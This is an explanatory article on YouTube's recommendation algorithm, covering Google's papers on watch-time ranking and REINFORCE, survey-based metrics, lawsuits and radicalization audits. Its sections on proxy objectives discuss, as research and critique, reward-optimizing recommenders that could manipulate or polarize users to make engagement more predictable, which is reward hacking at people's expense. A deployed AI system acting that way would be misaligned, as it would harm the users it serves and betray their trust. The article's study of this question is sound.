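# YouTube's recommendation algorithm: engagement optimization and the radicalization debate

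## How the 2016 system chose videos by predicted watch time

YouTube, Google's video-sharing service, uses a recommender system to decide which videos each viewer sees first. Such software selects and orders items for a user from a collection too large to browse. Since the late 2010s, critics have charged that YouTube's recommender leads viewers toward extremist and conspiracy videos, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Part of the debate is about what Google built the software to maximize. In 2016 three Google engineers published a description of the design that is unusually detailed on this point.

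YouTube shows recommendations in two main places, the home page and the "Up next" panel, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post on YouTube's blog by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at the company. The home page mixes personalized suggestions, videos from channels the viewer subscribes to, and news. The "Up next" panel appears beside or below the current video, and depending on the viewer's settings, a suggested video may start automatically when the current one ends. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of YouTube users said they watch these suggested videos at least occasionally, but only 15% said they do so regularly.

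In January 2018 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told an audience at the CES electronics show that recommendations drive 70% of all watch time, as Tubefilter (2018) reported in *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations*. Mohan gave Cheddar the same number that week, so the "more than 75 percent" that CBS News (2018) reported is probably an error. People were then watching about a billion hours of YouTube a day, according to Quartz. The 70% doesn't conflict with Pew's 15%, because Pew asked people how often they follow "up next" suggestions, while Mohan was counting hours, presumably including those that began on the home page. Viewing would not necessarily fall by 70% without recommendations, since somebody who clicks a suggested video might otherwise have searched for it. Goodrow gave no newer figure in his 2021 post, writing only that recommendations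 drive more viewing than subscriptions or search do.

### From clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to produce views. That rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not anyone kept watching, as YouTube admitted in an August 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Goodrow later illustrated the problem with a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks several promising thumbnails (the still images that represent videos on the page), but each video shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that measures clicks would count every one of these videos as a success.

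In March 2012 YouTube switched its suggested videos to favour watch time, and in October it announced the same change for search. YouTube explained in an August post that if viewers watch more, that "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It also gave commercial reasons. More viewing meant more chances of revenue for the people and companies who supplied the videos, and YouTube wanted to compete with television, which the average household still watched for several hours a day. Goodrow told Businessworld that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value.

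Views immediately dropped 20%, by Goodrow's account, while total watch time rose. Business Insider later reported, citing YouTube, that watch time had kept growing by 50% a year, though a service gaining viewers would have added hours under the old measure too. YouTube also set a target of more than a billion hours a day by 2016. Dawn reported that when a lawyer pressed Goodrow about that target in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026, he replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value. The formula that Google published in 2016 did rank videos by predicted watch time, though the current system may differ.

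### Two networks in sequence

That formula appears in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the outputs fit recorded examples. YouTube's models had about a billion parameters, and Google trained them on hundreds of billions of examples.

The design uses two networks. The first, called candidate generation, narrows millions of videos to a few hundred that may suit the viewer. The second, called ranking, scores those videos and sets their order on the page. The work is split mainly for speed, because a server has only tens of milliseconds to search the whole collection. That is too little time to examine every video closely, but enough to examine a few hundred.

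Google has since rebuilt much of the 2016 system. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, a later Google paper, describes a new first stage that searches tens of millions of videos. At AI Engineer's 2025 conference, a speaker described adapting Gemini, Google's large language model, to recommend YouTube videos. The system still seems to work in the same broad order, though. According to YouTube's Todd Beaupré, whose account PPC Land reported in 2026, it pulls in candidate videos when a viewer opens the app and then ranks them for that viewer.

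### Candidate generation: guessing the next watch

Covington and colleagues treated the first stage as a classification problem with about a million classes, one for each video. The model used what a viewer had done so far to predict which video that person would watch next.

Each video *i* has an embedding vᵢ, a list of numbers (256 in the published experiments) that training adjusts so that related videos lie close together. The network computes a matching list, u, for the viewer in the present context. The closeness comes from viewing patterns, so nobody has to label the videos by subject. Goodrow said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that YouTube might, for example, find that people who watch science videos also like jazz, and so occasionally offer jazz to a science viewer.

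The probability that viewer U in context C watches video *i* next is then a softmax:

P(next watch = i | U, C) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

The dot product vᵢ · u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the video and the viewer have large entries in the same positions with the same signs. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all videos *j* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there were only three videos, with dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

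The network that computed u needed an input of fixed length, but viewing histories vary in length. The engineers therefore averaged the embeddings of up to 50 recent watches, which worked better than adding them up or keeping the largest value in each position. They also split up to 50 recent searches into single words and word pairs and averaged the embeddings of those. They added the viewer's region, device, age and gender, mainly so that new viewers with no history would get reasonable suggestions. Several layers of computation turned these inputs into u. Without those layers, the network performed about as well as the older system it replaced, so the gain came from depth together with the extra inputs.

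In training, each video that a viewer had completed counted as a correct answer. YouTube also had likes and survey responses, but viewing records were orders of magnitude more numerous and covered obscure videos that hardly anyone rates. This stage did not use watch time itself.

The engineers trained the model with negative sampling. For each training example, they compared the video the viewer watched with a few thousand others drawn at random, then reweighted the result to correct for the sampling. Training ran more than 100 times faster than with the full softmax, which would have meant updating a million scores for every example.

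The training data covered several weeks, and a network that treats those weeks as one block will learn each video's average popularity over the period, which badly underrates a video that took off yesterday. So the engineers added a feature called "example age", which measures how long before the end of the training data a given watch took place. It does not measure the age of the video. When the system is serving viewers, they set the feature to zero so that the network predicts what people are watching now. In live tests, this greatly increased watch time on recent uploads.

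"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" also reports that predicting a viewer's next watch from earlier ones worked better than hiding a random item in the history and predicting it from the rest. People tend to watch a series in order and to start a musical genre with its most popular artists before moving to smaller niches. A model trained on randomly hidden items uses later watches to predict earlier ones, but those later watches aren't available when it makes real recommendations.

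After training, the system no longer needs to compute the probabilities. The softmax denominator is the same for every video, so the videos with the largest dot products are also the most probable. Choosing candidates becomes a nearest-neighbour search for the video embeddings that best match u, and fast approximate methods for this already existed.

### Ranking: weighting clicks by time

Because only a few hundred videos remained, the second network could use far more information about each. Covington and colleagues gave it hundreds of features. The most useful ones described how the viewer had interacted with similar videos, such as how many they had watched from the same channel and how long ago they last watched one on the same topic. Other features recorded earlier impressions, the times YouTube had shown the viewer a video's thumbnail, whether or not they clicked it. If YouTube had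 recently shown someone a video and they hadn't clicked it, the video ranked lower the next time the page loaded.

The engineers constantly changed the final ranking score as they ran live tests, but they described it as generally "a simple function of expected watch time per impression". They estimated this watch time by altering logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Its output can be read as odds, the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. If a video has N impressions and k clicks, ordinary logistic regression learns odds of k / (N − k).

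The alteration is in the weights. An unclicked impression still counts as 1. A clicked impression counts as Tᵢ, the time the viewer went on to spend watching the video. For a group of impressions that share one predicted probability p, training now minimizes

−[ΣTᵢ · ln p + (N − k) · ln(1 − p)]

and the minimum falls where

p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

These learned odds are close to the average watch time per impression because most impressions on YouTube get no click. Let E[T] = ΣTᵢ / N be that average, with unclicked impressions contributing zero, and let P = k / N be the click rate. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the odds by N gives E[T] / (1 − P). When P is small, this is roughly E[T] × (1 + P), which is close to E[T].

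Take two invented videos with 1,000 impressions each, and measure time in seconds:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Click rate | 10% | 4% |
| Watch time per click | 20 s | 300 s |
| Total watch time | 2,000 s | 12,000 s |
| Learned odds | 2,000 / 900 ≈ 2.2 | 12,000 / 960 = 12.5 |
| True watch time per impression | 2.0 s | 12.0 s |

Ranking by click rate puts A first, but ranking by the learned odds puts B first, by a factor of more than five. The odds overstate A's true value by 11% and B's by 4%, so the approximation slightly favors videos with high click rates, but far too little to change the order here.

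If A's viewers left after 20 seconds because the thumbnail had misled them, A is the sort of video the 2012 change was meant to push down. But the weights would be the same if A were a 20-second clip that everyone watched to the end and enjoyed, and B a 50-minute lecture that people gave up on after five minutes. YouTube had told video makers in 2012 that longer videos would not automatically win, because holding an audience for longer is harder. That is true, but the lecture in this example still gets the larger weight. YouTube had also said that it cared about the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched afterwards, but Tᵢ covers only the clicked video. Google later studied the effect on subsequent viewing in its reinforcement-learning work.

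The engineers tested the ranking network on pairs of videos that one viewer had seen on the same page, one clicked and one not. If the network scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. They then measured the mispredicted share of watch time across all pairs, which would be about 50% with random scoring. A network with no hidden layers (the intermediate layers between input and output) mispredicted 41.6% of watch time, while the best network, which had three, mispredicted 34.6%.

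Training that three-layer network with equal weights for clicked and unclicked impressions raised the loss by 4.1%, which Covington and colleagues called dramatic but unsurprising. An increase was to be expected because the test itself weights errors by watch time. The result is good evidence that weighting clicked impressions by watch time makes the network better at predicting watch time, but it has no bearing on whether watch time was the right thing to predict.

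### The surrogate problem

Covington and colleagues wrote that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction" and work from noisy signals of behaviour instead. They said recommendation often means solving a "surrogate problem" and hoping that the solution carries over to the real one. Their example was the assumption that accurate predictions of film ratings lead to good film recommendations. YouTube's surrogates were the next video watched in the first stage and watch time in the second. The researchers considered choosing a surrogate more art than science, and reported that the choice had an outsized effect on how the system performed with real viewers but was very hard to assess beforehand on stored data.

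The engineers also described a case where predicting the next watch too accurately made the recommendations worse. If a viewer has just searched for "taylor swift", the video they are most likely to watch next is one on the search results page. A classifier given that search will predict those videos and usually be right, but a home page that repeats the viewer's last search results performs very poorly as a set of recommendations. The engineers therefore discarded the order of the searches and gave the network an unordered collection of words from them, so that the input no longer showed which search came last.

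The engineers found such failures through live experiments, in which they gave some viewers a changed version of the system and compared engagement, meaning measurable use such as clicks and watch time. Viewers ignore a home page of old search results, so the engineers could spot that mistake quickly. But if viewers spent an evening watching videos they later regretted, the experiment would have recorded a gain. Goodrow gave this kind of regret as a reason YouTube began using survey answers as well as watch time.

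## Reinforcement learning and the problem of optimizing a proxy

The 2016 ranking formula credited a video only with the time people spent watching it. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a later Google system that also credits a video with what people watch over the next several hours. YouTube was already using this system to generate candidate videos when the paper came out. Covington, who led the 2016 paper, also co-wrote this one.

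In reinforcement learning, software takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in the future. This raised a new worry that a system rewarded for later viewing might collect more reward by changing what people want to watch.

### State, action and reward

The state, s, is a list of numbers that summarizes a viewer at one moment. A recurrent neural network, which processes events in order, updates the list as the viewer watches more videos. An action, a, is recommending one video out of millions. The reward is a number based on what the viewer then did, such as clicking or watching, and is zero if they didn't click. Google did not publish the exact reward formula.

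The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that assigns a probability to each video a in a given state s. It uses the same kind of softmax as the 2016 system, with s in place of the viewer's list u.

For each recommendation, the system adds up the rewards that followed over a period of 4 to 10 hours. Call that total R. Training then uses an algorithm called REINFORCE, which moves the model's parameters in the direction

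Σ R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of recommending video a in state s. REINFORCE takes a step in that direction for every recommendation in the data, and the step is larger when R is larger. Suppose the reward were minutes watched, and someone watched a 10-minute guitar lesson followed by two hours of concerts. The 2016 formula would credit the lesson with 10 minutes, but REINFORCE would also credit it with the concerts, without needing any information about why the person watched them.

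### Learning from other recommenders' choices

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained made the recommendations it learns from. This was not true at YouTube, because engineers collected data only every few hours and the logs included recommendations from quite different systems. Videos that the older systems showed often had more chances to earn reward than better videos they rarely showed, so without a correction the new policy partly copies the old ones.

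Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The older policy, β, chose the worst item most often (18% of the time) and the best item least often (2%). Uncorrected training gives each item a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often β chose it. The best and worst items therefore both end up at 4.5%, and the items in the middle are chosen most often. With the correction, the policy learned to choose the best item.

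The correction weights each training example by π(a | s) / β(a | s), the new policy's probability of recommending the video divided by that of the old policies. If the new policy would recommend a video ten times as often as the old ones did, each logged showing of that video counts ten times. The engineers couldn't read β from the logs because they didn't control all the recommenders, so they trained a second softmax to estimate it. They also capped the weight at e³, about 20, to keep a few examples with very large weights from dominating training. When they tried a cap of e⁵, about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

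An exact correction would need two more factors. One compares how often the new and old policies bring viewers to state s, and the other is the product of the π/β ratios for every later recommendation. That product can become enormous or tiny, which makes learning unstable. The engineers dropped both factors and accepted a slight bias.

### Filling a page

The π/β weight still trains a policy to find the single best video, whereas YouTube shows a page of them. To adapt it, the researchers assumed that a viewer interacts with at most one video on the page, and that its return doesn't depend on the others. If the system draws K times from the policy and removes duplicates, the probability that a given video appears is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Differentiating this with respect to π gives an extra multiplier for each training step:

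K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, a video with a probability of 0.001 gets a multiplier of about 15.8, so training raises its probability much faster than it would without the multiplier. At a probability of 0.2, the multiplier is about 0.56. Such a video already has a 97% chance of appearing in the 16 draws, so raising its probability further would gain little, and the smaller multiplier leaves more probability for other good videos.

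In a second simulation, one item was worth 10 points, another was worth 9, and eight others were worth 1 each. The ordinary correction put nearly all the probability on the 10-point item. With the multiplier and K = 2, the 9-point item also kept a large share. The formula's optimum is a split of about 53% to 47% between the two.

### What the live tests found

The engineers tested each change on YouTube viewers against the previous version, so the total gain isn't simply the sum of the gains in the table.

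| Change tested | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploration data | +0.07% | — |
| π/β correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K multiplier, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Exploration means recommending some videos at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most probable ones. This provides data on viewers' reactions to videos the model would otherwise rarely show. Only 5% of viewers supplied this data in the test, and the engineers expected a larger gain from a full launch.

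The π/β correction changed what the model suggested far more than how long people watched. The share of its nominations that came from outside the previous model's top-ranked videos nearly tripled. The number of videos viewed also rose, which Chen and colleagues took to mean that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment". In the next test, the number of videos viewed fell while viewing time rose, and they also counted that as an improvement. Both interpretations may be right, but they did not ask viewers in either test whether they enjoyed the videos.

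The model was also only one of many candidate generators, and the ranking stage still chose among all their suggestions.

### The proxy argument

Viewing time is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what designers or users want, like the surrogates that Covington and colleagues described. The simplest objection to this proxy is that people sometimes regret what they watched. Short-term viewing can even be a poor guide to long-term viewing. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not demoting them. A system that optimized only for the next few hours of viewing could have missed that gain.

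In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a system rewarded for clicks can not only show people what they already like but also change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views may be more predictable, so the system could get more clicks by making viewers more extreme. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the software wouldn't need any concept of politics.

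Researchers have since reproduced the effect with simulated viewers. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found that a standard learning algorithm used its early recommendations to polarize simulated users because this made later recommendations succeed more reliably. In 2022, Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues showed in simulation that penalizing a recommender for moving tastes too far from where they would have drifted on their own could prevent such manipulation while still producing engagement. These experiments show that the incentive can exist, but its strength on a real service depends on how users' tastes respond to recommendations, which a simulation has to assume.

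### The "addiction machine"

Kevin Roose brought the worry to a wide audience with *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), a New York Times profile of a young man who had drifted to the far right. Roose called YouTube's REINFORCE system "a kind of long-term addiction machine", built to get people to watch "not just one more video but many more". One of his sources was a conference talk by Minmin Chen, the REINFORCE paper's lead author. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), Roose said that finding a recording of the talk was the "biggest breakthrough" in his reporting.

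The New York Times reported that Chen told the conference the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised sitewide views by nearly 1%. A YouTube spokesman disputed that it was the most successful launch. The figure for views doesn't quite match the paper, in which the top-K change raised viewing *time* by 0.85% and slightly lowered the number of videos viewed. The spokesman also said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias toward popular videos. The paper supports this account of the π/β correction, but that correction, unlike the top-K change, left viewing time unchanged.

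Roose was right that the system optimizes for viewing beyond the next video, since the return R includes later viewing. "Addiction" is much harder to support. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.85% is about 30 seconds. An average could hide large effects on a few people, but the published tests didn't measure compulsive use.

The New York Times also quoted Chen as saying that Google could "really lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos. In the paper, a state is the list of numbers that the network computes from someone's viewing, and watching almost anything new will alter it. Leading users to a different state therefore doesn't necessarily mean changing their minds, as a general reader might assume. But the researchers also meant the state to capture a viewer's "evolving user interests", so the technical meaning doesn't make the remark harmless.

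### Could the system learn to change tastes?

The published design credits a recommendation only for viewing within a 4-to-10-hour period, which limits how far the system could learn to change users' tastes. If a video makes someone fonder of political commentary, it gets no credit for what they watch next month. But it does get credit if it puts them in the mood for more of the same that evening, so the system could learn to shape a session.

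The other limit comes from the factors that the engineers dropped. The logs record what followed a recommendation when older systems were choosing many of the later videos. Without the dropped factors, training doesn't adjust for the different states the new policy would lead viewers to, or for the different recommendations it would make there. Suppose that showing A, then B, then C would create a lasting taste for C, but the older systems almost never showed B after A. The training data would then contain little evidence that A is useful as a first step. The algorithm could still learn that A tends to precede long sessions under the old systems, but it is poorly suited to discovering a new multi-step plan.

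The paper gives little support to the claim that YouTube's system learned a long-term strategy of reshaping its viewers. But a recommender can change tastes without any such strategy. Chen and colleagues trained the model continuously on new events, with a delay of less than 24 hours. If its recommendations shifted somebody's interests, the next version would learn from the changed viewing and recommend more of the same. The 2016 system, which had no long-term reward, could have been part of the same feedback loop. Whether this happens to real viewers, and whether it moves them toward extremes, can't be determined from the equations and has to be studied through audits and viewing records.

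### Surveys as a better target

YouTube says it no longer relies on watch time alone. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. It checks the predictions against survey answers it held back from training.

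*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, a 2019 Google paper by Zhao, Hong and colleagues, named the "misalignment between user implicit feedback and true user utility" as a critical problem for ranking systems. The network it describes predicts several behaviours for each candidate video. Some measure engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and others measure satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. A formula combines the predictions into one score by weighted multiplication. The paper doesn't give the weights, but Google's engineers tuned them by hand and so decided how much satisfaction should count against engagement.

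Training one network to predict many things can make each prediction worse if the tasks conflict. Zhao and colleagues therefore split part of the network into "experts", small subnetworks that all the predictions share, and trained it to weight the experts separately for each prediction. In live tests, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07%. Some of that gain came from using a bigger network, since an ordinary network of the same size raised the two measures by 0.1% and 1.89%.

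The team also corrected for people's tendency to click videos near the top of the list. During training, a small side network learned how much of the clicking came from a video's position, and the engineers left position out when serving real viewers. This raised engagement by a further 0.24%. The correction targets one source of the feedback loop that the π/β weight addresses in candidate generation.

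Survey predictions are a better proxy than watch time in at least one respect. If someone watches a dull video to the end, hoping it will improve, the viewing counts as a success when measured by watch time, but a one-star rating would show that the viewer disliked it. Checking the model against held-back answers tests how well it predicts ratings, but not whether the people who answer surveys resemble those who don't, or whether an evening of five-star videos was time well spent. Ratings are weakest as an answer to Russell's argument, because if recommendations had changed a viewer's tastes, that viewer could honestly give the new videos five stars. YouTube concedes a version of this problem when it says that people may be very satisfied by flat-earth videos that it still doesn't want to recommend.

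In a September 2026 interview, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". PPC Land summarized the stated objective as long-term user value, which YouTube judges by whether people come back and feel that the service delivered value. Beaupré said the weight of each metric varies by person, moment and device. For example, time spent may matter more on a television, and likes may matter more on a phone, where they are easier to give. He gave no figures that would let outsiders check this. Coming back is also a form of engagement, and people also return out of habits they dislike.

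### Language models as recommenders

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest published system, which changes how YouTube finds candidate videos to recommend. The system uses an adapted version of the language model Gemini and went into production for both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short-form videos.

Earlier systems learned a separate embedding for each video. PLUM instead gives each video a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that the engineers derive from its content. The first code has 2,048 possible values, the second has 1,024, and so on, with each code adding finer detail. Training also makes the codes more similar for videos that people often watch together. The engineers then trained Gemini further on viewing histories and video descriptions so that it could handle these codes alongside ordinary words. Given a viewer's recent history, the model generates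 the Semantic ID of a video to recommend, one code at a time, much as a chatbot generates a sentence. More than 95% of the IDs it generates match real videos.

He et al. compared PLUM with YouTube's best existing candidate generator, which descends from the REINFORCE work. For long videos, PLUM spread its recommendations over 2.6 times as many videos, and viewers clicked them 1.42 times as often. They watched for 0.72 times as long per view but finished a larger fraction of each video, which suggests that PLUM picked shorter ones. The two models are almost equal on the 2016 measure, watch time per impression, since 1.42 × 0.72 is about 1.02.

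In live tests, adding PLUM's suggestions to the pool raised views of long videos by 0.80% and satisfaction by 0.06%, compared with giving the older model the same number of extra places. For Shorts, both rose by 0.39%.

PLUM still has the proxy problem. Its training targets are videos that people clicked, and the engineers choose among those examples using what they call a "handcrafted reward signal". A language model may have much more information about what a video contains, but Google's staff still have to decide which clicks count as good.

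### Engagement design in court

American courts have begun to hear claims about YouTube's design, though these claims concern harm to young users, not radicalization. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and YouTube appealed in July.

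The plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay because US law shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The verdict is therefore little evidence of how the recommender chooses videos.

By November, YouTube had agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion to thousands of school districts that accused it of building an addictive service, according to unnamed people cited in Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The deal would also add safeguards for teenagers, but it depends on a majority of the districts signing. Thousands of personal-injury suits against YouTube are still active.

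## Whether recommendations lead viewers to extremist videos

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". During the 2016 US presidential campaign, she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check quotations, and YouTube soon began recommending and autoplaying white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial, as she described in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), a New York Times opinion piece. Videos of Hillary Clinton's rallies led to claims that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, according to passages quoted in Vox's *Why online politics gets so extreme so fast* (2018). CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) reported that she compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps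 serving sugary, fatty food until customers' tastes adjust and they want more.

In *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube was liable for recommending the group's videos. The US Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the law protects recommendations.

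Tufekci's charge combines three claims: YouTube recommends extreme videos, people watch more of them as a result, and watching them changes what people believe. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people may not click on the videos YouTube recommends, and someone who watches an extremist video may have followed a link from another website.

### What YouTube recommends

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to measure a "radicalization pipeline". The researchers sorted 281 channels into three groups. The alt-right channels promoted white supremacist ideas. The "alt-lite" channels rejected that label but often flirted with the same ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" channels featured academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discussed contentious subjects without necessarily taking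 extreme positions. Another 68 channels, from large media outlets, served as a comparison.

"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" tracked users through 72 million comments because it had no viewing records. Of the people who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels in 2017 and could still be found in 2018, about 12% commented on an alt-right video that year, mostly on just one or two. The figure was about 5% for people who had started on the media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels in an earlier year.

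This shows that people moved but doesn't establish the cause. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, also objected that few viewers comment at all (one Peterson video had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments) and that people often comment to disagree. Horta Ribeiro's team had checked 900 random comments and found only five that criticized the video. That largely answers the objection about disagreement, but commenters could still differ from the majority of viewers, who don't comment.

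Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million video recommendations between May and July 2019, along with about 14,000 channel recommendations, which YouTube then displayed on channel pages. They simulated a person who starts on an alt-lite channel and clicks five recommendations at random. This person came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time with channel recommendations and about 0.05% of the time with video recommendations. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than three-quarters of video recommendations that led to channels outside the sample. The team put more weight on the channel result for this reason, but Tufekci's complaint was about recommended videos.

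Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded the opposite, that YouTube "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. They classified 816 political channels, most with over 10,000 subscribers, and used software to record daily which videos YouTube recommended beside each channel's videos. The recommendations favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent channels. Horta Ribeiro's team also found that alt-right videos were very rare among video recommendations, so the two teams disagree less on this point than it seems. Horta Ribeiro's team based its case for a pipeline mainly on the comments.

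Neither team logged in, so neither saw personalized recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev replied that, judging by Google's published description of the system, it would be odd for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to anonymous and logged-in viewers. But the same criteria can produce very different recommendations for viewers with different histories. Tufekci had just watched a series of Trump rallies, whereas an account with no viewing history shows what YouTube recommends to a newcomer. Horta Ribeiro's team conceded that personalization "could reveal a completely different picture".

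In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,639 American users in fall 2020 and recorded what YouTube recommended to the users' own accounts. Each user started from one of 24 assigned videos. Some then clicked whatever interested them, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the first recommendation.

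Republicans saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people when they could choose what to click, but not when they followed fixed rules. Brown's team concluded that YouTube users are in mild echo chambers, where the videos they watch mostly match their own views, mainly because of their own choices.

The team did find what they call content rabbit holes. The political slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations, whether or not people chose freely, and only the last two videos watched mattered much. These paths led to similar videos and a narrower range of views, but not, on average, to more extreme ones. The main weakness is that a convenience sample of participants did the task in a single session, so the experiment couldn't detect changes that build up over months.

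### What people watch

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues analyzed browsing records from January 2016 to December 2019 for 309,813 Americans in a panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. If recommendations pull people toward the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a viewing session goes on and be more common in long sessions than in short ones. The researchers found neither pattern. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start.

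This is good evidence against the idea that recommendations lead viewers to extremist videos within an evening. It is weaker evidence about slower effects, and 80% of sessions contained only one video. Over the four years, the far-right audience stayed at about 0.05% of users, but far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. This small audience may have watched more because of its own preferences, because recommendations reinforced them, or both.

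The team also recorded which page people had visited just before each video.

| Page visited before the video | Far-right channels | Left-leaning mainstream channels |
|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% |
| YouTube home page | 8% | 11% |
| Outside website | 41% | 34% |
| Search | 6% | 10% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues counted views from the home page as evidence against the recommender's influence, although much of that page consists of recommendations. Views that came from the home page or followed another video made up 44% of views for far-right channels and 51% for left-leaning ones. So recommendations may account for a large share of far-right viewing, but apparently a smaller share than for mainstream news.

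The records covered only desktop computers and did not include recommendations that people ignored. About 20% of the videos were no longer available when the researchers looked them up, some because YouTube had removed them for breaking its rules. The team had to estimate those videos' politics from what people watched around them, which is a weakness in a study of extremism because the removed videos may have included extremist ones.

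In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension between July and December 2020, which let the researchers see both recommendations and clicks. Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel. People who subscribed to at least one such channel made up about half of these viewers but accounted for 85% of the views. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

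Many of the participants had answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicted that people with the lowest scores for hostile sexism would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week, while people with the highest scores would watch for 51 minutes. This suggests that many viewers already held attitudes like those in the videos.

Chen and Nyhan's team also defined a "rabbit hole" strictly, as following a recommendation to a more extreme category of channel while not subscribed to any channel in that category. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, among 3% of participants. For 1% of participants, or about a dozen people, the recommendation led to an extremist channel.

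The main weakness of the study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues is that earlier recommendations could have led to the subscriptions. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would count in 2020 as having sought it out. The browser extension also did not record viewing on phones, and the researchers treat their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound.

### Counterfactual bots

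None of these studies shows what the same person would have watched if they had only followed the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to try to estimate this. Horta Ribeiro and Robert West worked on both this study and the 2019 audit.

The team selected 125 viewing histories from a Nielsen desktop panel covering October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right material and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three clicked only recommendations. One took the top "Up next" video, one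 took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the home page.

The researchers scored each video from left to right according to its channel and calculated

preference = partisanship of the real viewer's path − partisanship of the recommendation path

The recommendation path was less partisan for all three kinds of bot, which made the result positive. A recommender that pulled people toward the extreme would have produced a negative result. The gap was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. In the "Up next" comparison, each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003. The standard deviation of the partisanship scale is 0.08, so thirty more such videos would widen the gap by slightly more than one standard deviation.

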